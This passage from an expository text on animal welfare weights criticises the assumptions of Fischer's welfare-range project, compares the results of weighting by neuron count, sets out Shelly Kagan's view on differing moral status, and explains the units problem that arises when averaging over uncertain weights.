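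The weights are also disputed as measures of welfare. The project assumes that only pleasure and pain affect welfare, and it treats an animal's traits as evidence of how intensely it feels them. But an animal with half the traits need not feel half as strongly, and scientists have studied some species far less than others. Weighting by neuron count would give very different results. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so the bee's weight would fall from 0.07 to about 0.00001. An African elephant has about 257 billion, so it would outweigh the farmer three to one, though nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

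Another assumption of Fischer's project is that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Shelly Kagan disagrees in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks that animals differ in moral status, so the same amount of pain can count for less in an animal with simpler mental abilities. Someone who accepts this would need another set of weights for moral status, and a similar set for options if status affects how much those count.

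Averaging over uncertain weights also brings back the problem of units. Suppose an elk's welfare range is equally likely to be half or twice a wolf's. With the wolf as the unit, the elk's expected range is (0.5 + 2)/2, or 1.25 wolves. With the elk as the unit, the wolf's expected range is 1.25 elk. So whichever animal is the unit, the other seems to have more at stake.
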